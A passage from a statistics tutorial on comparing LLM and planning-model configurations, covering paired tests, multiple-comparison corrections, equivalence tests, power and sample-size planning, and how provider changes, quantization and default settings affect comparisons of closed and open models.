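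A Bayesian estimate can also give the probability that one configuration is better, which Bowyer and colleagues consider a major advantage. Their paired method assumes beforehand that all pairs of solve rates are equally likely and that the two sets of results are probably positively correlated. A simpler version assumes beforehand that all combinations of probabilities for the four cells of the table above are equally likely. It gives an interval of about −1 to 15 points and a 95% probability that revision is better.

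That 95% is consistent with p = 0.14, since both come from the same evidence. The remaining 4.8% is exactly half the mid-p value, as it always is under this starting assumption. The 95% looks more impressive partly because it counts only one direction, and partly because the assumption treats an advantage for revision as no less likely than an advantage for the single call. Someone who knows that most new methods make no difference should start from a more sceptical assumption and would end up less confident.

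An unpaired Bayesian analysis of the same scores gives revision only an 84% chance of being better. Bowyer and colleagues consider the unpaired analysis acceptable because it is easier to program, but here ignoring the pairing discards a lot of information.

### Several runs of each configuration

If each configuration is run several times, the researcher averages each configuration's scores on each problem, then subtracts one configuration's average from the other's. This gives one difference for each of the 100 problems. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √100.

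Pooling the attempts is as wrong here as it is for a single score. Counting the 12–5 result three times would give counts of 36 and 15 and a sign test p-value of about 0.005, without any new evidence.

Averaging runs reduces the run noise that pairing leaves behind. Suppose each method has a within-problem variance of 0.06, as in the three-run example of the last section. Run noise then accounts for 0.12 of the paired difference's variance of 0.165, and differences between problems account for the other 0.045. With three runs of each method, the variance drops to 0.045 + 0.12/3 = 0.085. If the average difference is still 7 points, the interval narrows from ±8.0 to ±5.7 points and no longer includes zero. More runs would narrow it further, but never below ±4.2 points.

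Wang shows a similar effect in a comparison of two training methods, tested on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive versions of the model saved during training raised this to 3.5.

The sign test no longer fits averaged results, because a difference can now be one third or two thirds. A permutation test can replace it. If the configurations are interchangeable, swapping their labels on any problem makes no difference, so the procedure is:

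1. Calculate the average difference over all problems.
2. For each problem, toss a coin and reverse the sign of its difference on heads.
3. Calculate the average again, and repeat many thousands of times.
4. Report the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

With one attempt per problem, this is the exact sign test again. It doesn't rely on a bell curve, so it works with few problems. But it assumes that the configurations are interchangeable on every problem, which is a stronger assumption than equal overall solve rates. If one method is much better on a few problems and slightly worse on many, the average difference could be zero, but the test's error rate could be wrong in a small sample.

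The bootstrap is less suitable than the sign test for small samples. Wang's derivation that the two give the same answer relies on a normal approximation, which needs many discordant problems. When 12 discordant problems favor one configuration and 5 favor the other, the bootstrap's p-value is about 0.085 and the sign test's is 0.14.

Methods that write one program to solve a whole domain need a different permutation test, one that shuffles whole runs between the methods, because every result in a run depends on the same program. Three runs of each method can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so p can't be lower than 0.10. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways and the minimum p is 0.029.

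### When the problems come from a few domains

Pairing removes the effect of some domains being harder than others, but the advantage of one method can also vary by domain. Here are two ways in which the 12–5 result might be spread over five domains of 20 problems:

| Domain | Concentrated gain | Even gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–1 | 3–1 |
| B | 7–0 | 2–1 |
| C | 2–2 | 3–1 |
| D | 1–1 | 2–1 |
| E | 1–1 | 2–1 |

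In the concentrated case, revision helped in only one of the five domains. A t interval from the domain differences is 7 ± 19 points, so the data provide very little evidence about other domains.

In the even case, the same calculation gives 7 ± 3.4 points, which is narrower than the ±8 from treating all 100 problems as independent. This interval is too narrow to trust. With only 20 problems per domain, random variation alone should give the domain differences a standard deviation of about 9 points, but here it is less than 3. A standard deviation estimated from five numbers can easily be much too small by chance.

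A permutation test for clustered problems should reverse the signs of all the differences in a domain together. Five domains give only 32 sign combinations, so p can't be lower than 0.063 even if revision wins in all five. Reaching p < 0.05 takes at least six domains, just as it takes at least six discordant problems in the sign test.

Clustering can make a comparison much less precise even on a large benchmark. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. One pair was 6.6 points apart, but the gap came mainly from certain subjects. Accounting for clustering by subject made the gap's standard error 5.6 times larger, which widens the interval from about ±0.9 points to about ±5.

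*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scored models on 635 rules grouped into scenarios. Allowing for the grouping, it found uncertainties of 15 to 25 points in the individual scores, and it rightly recommends paired comparisons instead. But its paired test treats the 635 rules as independent, so its p-values are probably too small. The largest gain it highlights, 24.3 points for GPT-5.3-chat, may well remain significant after correcting for the grouping, but small gains might not.

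### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten configurations make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and every pair gets a test with a true 5% error rate, two or three of the 45 tests will find a difference on average. The chance of at least one false finding is about 63%. (It would be 90% if the tests were independent, but each configuration appears in nine of them.)

The Holm procedure keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it passes, the next is compared with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. All the remaining comparisons then fail too. For a new method tested against four baselines, this might give:

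| Baseline | p | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Difference found |
| B | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Difference found |
| C | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | Not found, stop |
| D | 0.200 | – | Not found |

Without a correction, the difference from baseline C would also have counted as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses 0.0125 for every test and would have missed the difference from baseline B. Holm gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for tests.

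With 45 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0011, which in the exact sign test takes at least 11 discordant problems, even if they all favor the same configuration. A researcher who cares only about whether the new method beats each of nine others should therefore plan nine tests instead of 45. If the claim is that the new method beats every baseline, no correction is needed, because every test must be significant to support that claim.

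Papers differ in whether they correct p-values for multiple tests. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in model answers, applies the Holm correction whenever it reports a family of paired tests. *NeutronGym* states that its p-values are unadjusted and gives the discordant counts, so readers can make the correction themselves.

### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

A correction accounts only for the tests that the researcher reports. In the concentrated example, revision won 7–0 in domain B, which gives p = 0.016. If the researcher looked at all five domains and picked the best, there were five tests, and the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01 to be significant. A paper that reported only domain B would seem to have good evidence because readers wouldn't know about the other four tests.

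Choosing the direction of the test after seeing the results has a similar effect. A one-sided test counts only splits that favour revision and gives p = 0.072 instead of 0.14. That is legitimate only if the researcher would have ignored any result in the other direction. Adding problems until p drops below 0.05 is the same kind of error, because each look at the data is another chance to get a low p by luck.

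Kotawala rightly specifies the family of comparisons before looking at any p-values. However, one of the two families compares models with neighbouring ranks, and the results determine which models are neighbours. The other family, all 45 pairs among the top ten, avoids this problem. A surprising, unplanned comparison is best reported as a lead and tested on new problems.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no difference"

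The result of 47 against 40 isn't significant at the 5% level, but it would be wrong to report that revision makes no difference. The interval of −1.4 to 15.1 points includes both zero and a gain of 15 points, which would be a big improvement.

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) splits the gain from having a second model revise a draft into parts, including the effect of solving the question again and the effect of the draft's content. For one pair of models on 198 GPQA questions, solving again raised the score by 14.6 points, with 45 discordant questions in favour and 16 against. The draft's content added a further 4.5 points, with 16 in favour and 7 against (p = 0.095). The Bonett-Price interval for that gain is −0.4 to 9.4 points, so the content might add nothing or might add nine points. With a second pair of models, the content appeared to lower the score by 3.0 points, which was also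 not significant.

To show that method X is better than method Y, a researcher has to compare them directly, rather than compare their p-values against a baseline. X might beat the baseline with p = 0.03 and Y with p = 0.14 even though their scores differ by a single problem.

In a small local test, Rao and Jaggi found almost no difference between limiting a model's input and giving it everything. They call the question unresolved because none of their paired intervals was narrow enough to establish equivalence.

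### Equivalence tests

To show that two configurations are practically equal, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. An equivalence test then makes two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the new configuration is worse by at least the margin and one against the possibility that it is better by at least the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the configurations are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. (It is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.)

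With a margin of 5 points, Bonett-Price intervals give these results:

| Problems | Discordant | Exact p | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12–5 | 0.14 | −0.1 to 13.8 | No |
| 100 | 6–5 | 1.00 | −4.8 to 6.8 | No |
| 1,000 | 60–55 | 0.71 | −1.3 to 2.3 | Yes |

In the second row, p is 1 and the scores differ by one problem, but the data still don't establish that the two methods are equivalent, which a small benchmark can rarely do.

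Often a researcher only needs to rule out a loss, for example when replacing a method with one that uses less compute. This calls for a non-inferiority test, and *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a version for paired results that matches Tango's interval. In the first row of the table, the lower limit is −0.1, so revision is non-inferior to the single call within 5 points, even though the data show neither that it is better nor that the two are equivalent.

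The margin should depend on how the method will be used. If revision costs seven times as much as a single call, a buyer might decide that a gain of under 5 points isn't worth paying for. The margin should also be set before anyone sees the interval, because someone who had already seen it could pick a margin of 7 points and turn the second row into a success.

### Reporting sizes and intervals instead of verdicts

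A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the sign test with an example in which a repair method fixes 8 of 20 instances and breaks 1. The exact p-value is 0.039, the same as for 8 fixed and 1 broken out of 100 in the earlier table. But the gain is 35 points with 20 instances (95% interval about 5 to 58) and 7 points with 100 (about 0.6 to 13). Someone deciding whether to use the method needs the gain and its interval more than the p-value.

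A large enough experiment can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In an example from Wang, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. Enough attempts at each question would make this one-percentage-point difference significant, but a majority vote over many attempts would bring both models to 100%.

Whether a gap counts as significant can also depend on details that don't matter. Kotawala compared two open models on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and found a gap of 0.46 points. The large-sample test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, so the gap is significant at the 0.05 level only under the first. Under either test, the interval is about 0 to 0.9 points, so the gap is small even at the upper end.

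Tests are still useful because a fixed threshold makes it harder to exaggerate a weak result, and Holm's correction is a simple way to handle many comparisons. Intervals also need a correction if readers will pick out the most striking of 45 intervals. A simple one is to give each interval a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/45, or about 99.9%. Readers who only check whether an interval contains zero are using it as a significance test. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* recommends using intervals to weigh the strength of the evidence instead.

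Miller suggests a table that lists each difference with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. In a fictional example, one model leads by 2.5 points on MATH and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval. The smaller gap is the reliable one because MATH has 5,000 questions and HumanEval has 164. The interval for MATH is 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the interval for HumanEval, −7.2 to 1.0, includes zero.

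When each problem is either solved or failed, it also helps to report the discordant counts, because readers can use them to calculate any of the tests and intervals above. A report could then state the invented result in one sentence: "Revision solved 47 of 100 problems and the single call solved 40, a difference of 7 points (95% interval −1.4 to 15.1; 12 problems solved only by revision, 5 only by the single call; exact p = 0.14)."

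## Deciding how many problems and runs are needed

An interval from −1.4 to 15.1 points usually means the experiment was too small to answer its question. A researcher can predict this, because the size of an experiment largely determines how small a difference it can detect.

The power of an experiment is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Suppose that 12% of all planning problems are solved only by revision with feedback and 5% only by a single call, so revision's true advantage is 7 points. With 100 problems, the large-sample paired test would detect this advantage only about 41% of the time. The observed gap usually has to reach about 8 points to be significant, so experiments that find a significant advantage tend to overstate it.

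Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect 80% of the time at that level.

### The number of problems for a paired test

An observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one, so for 80% of experiments to pass that line, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. The paired standard error is √((d − δ²)/n), where *d* is the share of problems that are discordant, δ is the true difference and *n* is the number of problems. Setting δ to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

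```
n = 7.85 · (d − δ²) / δ²
```

If 20% of problems are discordant, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 150 problems, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of problems needed. Detecting the 7-point advantage above, with 17% of problems discordant, takes about 265.

Kotawala checked this kind of calculation on three pairs of open models by drawing 1,000 random sets of questions of the calculated size for each pair. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of those sets.

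Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable difference, √(7.85·d/(n + 7.85)):

| Problems | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | none | 25 points |
| 100 | 8.5 points | 12 points | 15 points |
| 300 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 4.8 points |

Thirty problems can reveal only very large differences. The difference between two methods can't be larger than the discordant share, and with 20% discordant, the exact sign test would detect even the full 20-point difference only 57% of the time. The formula also overestimates power with so few problems. In the 25-point case, the exact test's power is about 67% instead of 80%. With 100 problems, a researcher can expect to detect differences of about 10 to 15 points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the matched-budget studies.

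### Choosing the numbers to put in

δ should be the smallest difference that would matter to a user. The difference from a small pilot experiment is a poor substitute because it is mostly noise. A pilot is more useful for estimating *d*, though still imprecise. If 5 of 30 pilot problems are discordant, the 95% Wilson interval for the discordant share is 7% to 34%, so the required number of problems could vary almost fivefold. It is safer to plan for a value near the upper end.

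Without a pilot, the researcher can use Wang's rule of thumb that the variance of a paired difference is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate. For a solve rate near 50%, the researcher replaces *d* − δ² with 0.25, and detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 785 problems.

The discordant share depends on which methods are compared, so one benchmark can have several minimum detectable differences. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared ways of answering questions about videos. Adding evidence to the prompt changed few outcomes, with 2.5% to 7.5% of questions discordant, while choosing different video frames changed more. A 3.0-point gain from added evidence therefore had stronger statistical support than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions.

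General-purpose power calculators can lead to too few questions when two models answer the same ones. For models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the correct number is 1,028. Kotawala got 515 from three of five tools and formulas by multiplying their output by one minus the correlation, a natural adjustment for pairing. The result is about half what it should be because these three include the variance of only one of the two scores.

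Making several planned comparisons also requires more problems. With four baselines, each tested at a threshold of 0.05/4, the 7.85 in the formula rises by 42% to 11.2.

If a result is barely significant, the experiment had about half the problems needed to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, since 1.96² is about half of 2.80². If the true difference equals the observed one, repeating the experiment with the same number of problems has only a 50% chance of giving a significant result.

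### When the baseline leaves too little room

A strong baseline can leave too few errors for any improvement to be statistically significant. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, found this with methods that use a confidence signal to decide when to replace a model's answer. The model's ordinary answers were wrong on only four of 60 school maths problems. A method that corrected all four and changed no other answers would have reached only p = 0.125 on the sign test, which needs at least six discordant problems (those that only one method gets right) to reach p < 0.05.

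Three of the methods replaced no answers on the 60 problems, so the experiment couldn't show whether their replacements would have helped. Sethi recommends reporting the number of baseline errors and how often the tested method intervened. A researcher can check both in a pilot.

The experiment would have had low statistical power even with more errors to correct. Sethi calculates that with 60 tasks, a method that fixed 5% of them and broke none would produce a significant result 7.9% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 157 tasks.

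### More problems or more attempts

A researcher can also reduce noise by making several attempts at each problem and averaging them. Miller works out the benefit for the earlier example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that problem noise is 1/12 and run noise is 1/6. With *K* attempts per problem, the run noise shrinks to 1/(6*K*), which multiplies the total by

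```
(1 + 2/K) / 3
```

| Attempts per problem | Variance compared with one attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 10 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 33% |

A second attempt at each problem removes a third of the single-attempt variance, but going from six attempts to ten removes only another 4 percentage points. A third of the single-attempt variance comes from the choice of problems, and more attempts can't reduce it.

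*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that averaging 16, 32 and 64 runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 left standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points. These figures cover only the noise between runs. If the problems varied in difficulty as in Miller's example, the choice of 30 problems would by itself contribute a standard deviation of 5.3 points, however many runs the researcher averaged.

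The same limit appears in reinforcement learning, where researchers train a program repeatedly from different random seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) tested programs on 64 maps and found that, for one type of network, no number of seeds could bring the uncertainty down to 5 points, because the choice of maps alone contributed more than 5.

For comparisons, Miller replaces *d* − δ² in the sample-size formula with the separate sources of noise:

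```
n = 7.85 · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²
```

Here ω² is the problem noise in the difference, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the run noise of the two configurations. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller uses 1/9 for ω², but the stated assumptions (a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12. With that correction, the minimum detectable difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

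Miller also suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation for detecting a 3-point difference with no run noise. With the example's run noise and one attempt per question, detecting the same difference would take about 3,600 questions.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose each method can make 600 attempts in total. In the invented comparison of revision with a single call, run noise contributed 0.12 to the variance of the paired difference, and differences between problems contributed 0.045. The possible splits are:

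| Problems | Attempts per problem | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 3 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 6 | 7.1 points |
| 30 | 20 | 11.5 points |

Adding a new problem is better than repeating an old one if both take the same compute, because a new problem reduces both the noise from the choice of problems and the noise from randomness between attempts. One attempt at each of 100 problems is about as informative as 20 attempts at each of 30 problems, and it uses a sixth of the compute.

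Repeated attempts become worthwhile when problems are scarce or expensive. If a new problem has its own cost, on top of the attempts at it, the best number of attempts per problem is

```
K = √( (run noise / problem noise) · (cost of a new problem / cost of one attempt) )
```

In the first budget example, one attempt by each method cost about $0.09 in total. If an expert charges $1 to write and check a planning problem, the best *K* is between five and six. If a program generates the problems for almost nothing, one attempt per problem is best, but repeating some problems is still useful for measuring the run noise.

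The exception is a method that writes one program to solve a whole domain, which needs more programs rather than more problems.

### Wang's measurements of both kinds of noise

In a single model's score, problem noise is often larger than run noise. Wang found that run noise is usually larger in the difference between two models' scores, because pairing their scores by problem cancels much of the problem noise but leaves the run noise.

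On MATH500, the standard error from problem noise was typically less than half that from run noise. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth. Averaging 36 attempts per problem for those two versions would shrink the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

The balance between run noise and problem noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code does, run noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and problem noise was larger at 0.2, although the total noise was about the same. Averaging over runs would therefore help more at 0.8.

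Wang illustrates the combined benefit with HumanEval's 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

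Pairing and averaging each help moderately, but together they remove most of the noise. The last column gives the smallest observed gap that would be significant. A true difference must be about 1.4 times that gap for 80% power, so the best analysis would reliably detect differences of roughly 3 to 6 points.

Averaging several attempts measures how often one attempt succeeds, which Wang warns may be the wrong quantity to measure. If users take a majority vote over many answers, even a large difference in the average success rate can disappear.

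With a sound verifier and enough retries, the ranking can reverse, as it did for the two prompts in the earlier example about tuning a baseline. Further training can also cause this by making a model more consistent but less varied. Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, but not when the goal is the best possible benchmark score or when the change being tested affects how varied the answers are. For a retry or voting method, the researcher should therefore average over complete uses of the method, at the budget that users would have.

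### How many runs coding agents need

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent a researcher needs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their formula is

```
runs = 2 · (2.80 · σ / δ)²
```

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With 80% power at the 5% level, it gives these numbers for the smallest, median and largest σ in their experiments:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
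|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Running two agents nine times each means 9,000 attempts, and raising the statistical power from 80% to 95% would take 15 runs of each. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a study with ten runs per agent can reliably detect differences of 2 points or more.

The smallest numbers in the table assume that the researcher already knows σ. If the researcher instead runs each agent twice and uses a t test that estimates σ from those four totals, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the median σ is only about 45%. Results on individual tasks give a much better estimate of σ. In a simulation by Wang with 100 problems and five attempts at each, estimates of the run noise based on totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on individual problems.

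These numbers of runs also apply only to the same 500 tasks. If the difference between two agents varied from task to task as much as in the invented planning example, the minimum detectable difference on similar tasks in general would be about 2.7 points, even with unlimited runs on the 500. Nine runs could then establish a 2-point advantage on SWE-bench Verified but not on software issues in general.

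### A narrow interval for a fixed benchmark

Sometimes the aim is only to estimate the score that a large planned evaluation would have given. Cheng, Du and colleagues (*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, 2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, or 4,400 outputs, when the budget covers only 1,100. They make one of the five planned runs, chosen at random, for every task and a second run for 220 randomly chosen tasks.

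The second runs show how often two runs of the same task disagree. If they rarely do, the skipped runs would probably have given the same results as the ones made, so the interval can be narrow. With only one run per task, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the other four would agree, so the interval would have to allow for disagreement.

If the runs to make were repeatedly chosen at random, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score of the full grid of 4,400. This guarantee holds whatever the outcomes are, even if they depend on one another. However, it covers only these tasks and planned runs, so it doesn't account for problem noise. The interval is also for one configuration's score, while a comparison needs an interval for the difference in scores.

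Cheng and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly sampling from recorded LiveCodeBench results for 16 model configurations. They compared it with picking 1,100 of the 4,400 outputs completely at random. The method's intervals were narrower on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The median configuration needed 1,100 outputs instead of 1,760 to reach an average width of 4 points.

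The method worked well here because repeated runs mostly agreed. In the median configuration, all five runs gave the same result on 89% of tasks. The method helped least with the two DeepSeek-R1 models, narrowing one interval by 4% and widening the other by 5%. A version that skipped some tasks to allow more repeats gave intervals about 30% wider than random sampling did. In tests with coding agents that could make up to two attempts per run, the main method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 settings. Researchers should therefore check how often runs agree before relying on the method.

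### When the budget is too small

If the minimum detectable difference is larger than any plausible gain, the researcher can limit the claim to the problems tested. In the invented comparison, 100 problems with three attempts each can detect a difference of about 8.2 points if the claim covers similar problems, but 5.6 points if it covers only those 100. Claiming less about the size of the difference can also help. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to see how many tasks would have led to the same decisions as the full benchmark. For SWE-bench Lite, 35% of the tasks were enough to decide whether one agent was better by more than 10 points, but even 95% left too many comparisons undecided when the question was which agent was better.

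Generating more problems is often the best solution in planning, where a program can produce new starting states and goals and VAL can check the answers. The new problems should be as varied as the claim is broad. If problems come in groups of average size *m*, and differences within a group have correlation *r*, the required number of problems is multiplied by

```
1 + (m − 1) · r
```

In Kotawala's 6.6-point MMLU-Pro comparison, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but it raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621 because each subject had about 859 questions. With 20 questions per subject, the same correlation would raise the required number by only 68%, so it is better to use many small subjects than a few large ones.

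Variants of the same problem also form groups. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turned 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions into 126 by changing their numbers. If results on variants of the same question had a correlation of 0.8, the 126 would give only about as much precision as 29 independent questions.

If neither option is practical, the researcher can report the result as exploratory, with its interval and the minimum detectable difference, and leave the claim for a larger experiment. Sethi does this with small gains from a single run. One success can be important evidence if it was almost impossible beforehand, such as solving a famous open problem. But Wang points out that once a benchmark of hard tasks has some successes, comparing scores on it requires the usual statistics.

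### Stopping early without inflating false findings

Adding runs or problems until a result becomes significant makes a false finding more likely. If two methods are equally good, the chance of a false finding is about 19% when a researcher tests them after every 100 problems, up to 1,000, and stops if p drops below 0.05. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) confirmed in simulations with six equally good models that ordinary tests were valid when run once at a planned point, and that repeated checking alone inflated the errors.

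Group sequential tests, which come from clinical trials, let a researcher check the results at a few planned points by using stricter significance thresholds. With the O'Brien–Fleming rule and one check halfway through, the researcher stops early only if p is below about 0.005, and otherwise uses a threshold of about 0.048 at the end. The final test is therefore almost as powerful as an ordinary one, and a large difference can still end the experiment early. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) combined this rule with McNemar's test to look for hidden biases in model decisions, using 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs at the final stage.

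Anytime-valid methods, such as confidence sequences and e-processes, let the researcher check results after every problem and stop at any point, but they require stronger evidence. Kotawala calculates that on MMLU-Pro, this raises the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15. One pair of models had an ordinary p-value of 0.00006 but didn't pass the anytime-valid threshold. These methods suit leaderboards that keep adding results, while a few planned looks are usually enough for a single paper. Both approaches still need many questions when models have similar scores, and comparing such models may take almost the whole benchmark, according to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026).

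A researcher who wants to measure a score rather than choose a winner can stop collecting data once the interval is narrow enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) proposes a Bayesian version of this rule, arguing that a Bayesian estimate remains valid whatever the stopping rule. Even with a Bayesian estimate, someone who stops as soon as one method has a 95% probability of being better will pick a winner too often when the methods are equal. Pilditch's method also requires the problems to come in random order and the model to stay the same. The second requirement is hard to guarantee if the provider can update the model during the test.

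## Reporting closed and open models on planning benchmarks

If a provider replaces a model halfway through a test, the score mixes results from two models and doesn't accurately measure either. Open models carry a similar risk when a company hosts them, because the company can change how it runs them. Closed and open models also differ in price, default settings and how much a researcher can inspect.

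These comparisons usually end in one of two claims. "This model is better" is about the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so it should hold under any reasonable prompt, setting, budget and provider. "This configuration is better at this cost" is about one complete setup at the prices on one date. This second claim needs much less evidence and is the one a buyer can use. Nobody outside the company can run a closed model's weights without the service around them, so outsiders can never fully test a claim about the weights alone.

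### What differs besides the weights

A model's name may not identify its weights. Corrêa and colleagues ran the open model DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's service, under the name `deepseek-reasoner`. In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that this name now led to a newer model, V4-Flash, and would stop working on 24 July. Someone who reran the original code in May would have tested V4-Flash without knowing it. DeepSeek later upgraded the V4-Flash service to a retrained version with the same architecture and size. By November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) referred to a model as `deepseek-flash`, with no version in the name.

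Closed models can be withdrawn. Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* set 9 March 2026 as the withdrawal date for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the models in the planning comparison. Nobody can now repeat that part of the experiment through Google's Gemini service, while anyone with enough hardware can still run DeepSeek-R1. They would have to use DeepSeek-R1 itself, though. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, couldn't get access to it and tested "Llama DeepSeek R1", a Llama model trained to imitate it, so the score on their 93 planning problems isn't a score for DeepSeek-R1.

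Services also change without announcement. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded its probabilities for the most likely next tokens. They flagged a change when the average probabilities shifted from one day to the next by far more than was normal for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open models.

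Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes partly because most of the endpoints served them, but their rate of change was also higher. The hosts of open models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which account for the other three changes. At the higher rate, a two-week experiment has about a 4% chance of encountering a change. The monitoring can't show whether a change affected accuracy, and no provider confirmed a particular change, although the host Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. A researcher can limit the damage by alternating between the configurations problem by problem, so that any change affects only part of the comparison, and by repeating a few problems at the end.

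Default settings can favour one side as well. Corrêa and colleagues left the maximum output length at each provider's default. A conventional planner solved one of their problems with a plan of 1,438 actions. At ten tokens per action, that plan would take more than 14,000 tokens to write out, so a model with a low default could fail even if it had found a correct plan. In Goebel and Zips's tests, the two Gemini models sometimes produced no plan because they ran out of output tokens.

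Even the interface used to query a model can affect its score. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* mentions that the developer MiniMax measured a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one copied from OpenAI. Researchers can also read all of an open model's reasoning, but they usually see only a summary and a token count from a closed one.

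### Providers, precision and price

For open models, Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in scores. When it ran several open models on GPQA and changed only the provider, every model's scores differed, even after averaging four runs. Some providers cut off answers early or had lower output limits than they advertised, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. On Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning-effort setting never reached OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so all three effort levels performed the same.

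In this experiment, Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it avoids doing in its published benchmark scores. The differences are therefore larger than an evaluator would get after fixing the errors, but one who doesn't look for errors could publish them as differences between models. *how far behind are open models* warns that such errors may exaggerate the lead of closed models, because people with private benchmarks may use outside hosts to avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers.

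Providers can also quantize the weights, which means reducing their numerical precision, for example from 16 bits per number to 8, to save memory and computation. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b. The six that used an 8-bit format scored on average 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than the 13 that used a 16-bit format. The exact sizes of these differences are doubtful, since AIME has only 30 problems and the paper gives the largest gap between endpoints as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, observed in August 2025 that knowing a host's quantization doesn't let a user predict how well the model will perform, so stating the precision isn't enough either.

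Price is a poor guide to the hardware a service runs on. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most providers list popular open models at close to the developer's own price, while speed varies much more. Prices can vary more for a model with no official host. Gao and colleagues found prices from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens across the endpoints for gpt-oss-120b.

Someone who runs an open model on rented hardware pays by the hour instead:

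```
cost per million tokens = hourly cost / millions of tokens generated per hour
```

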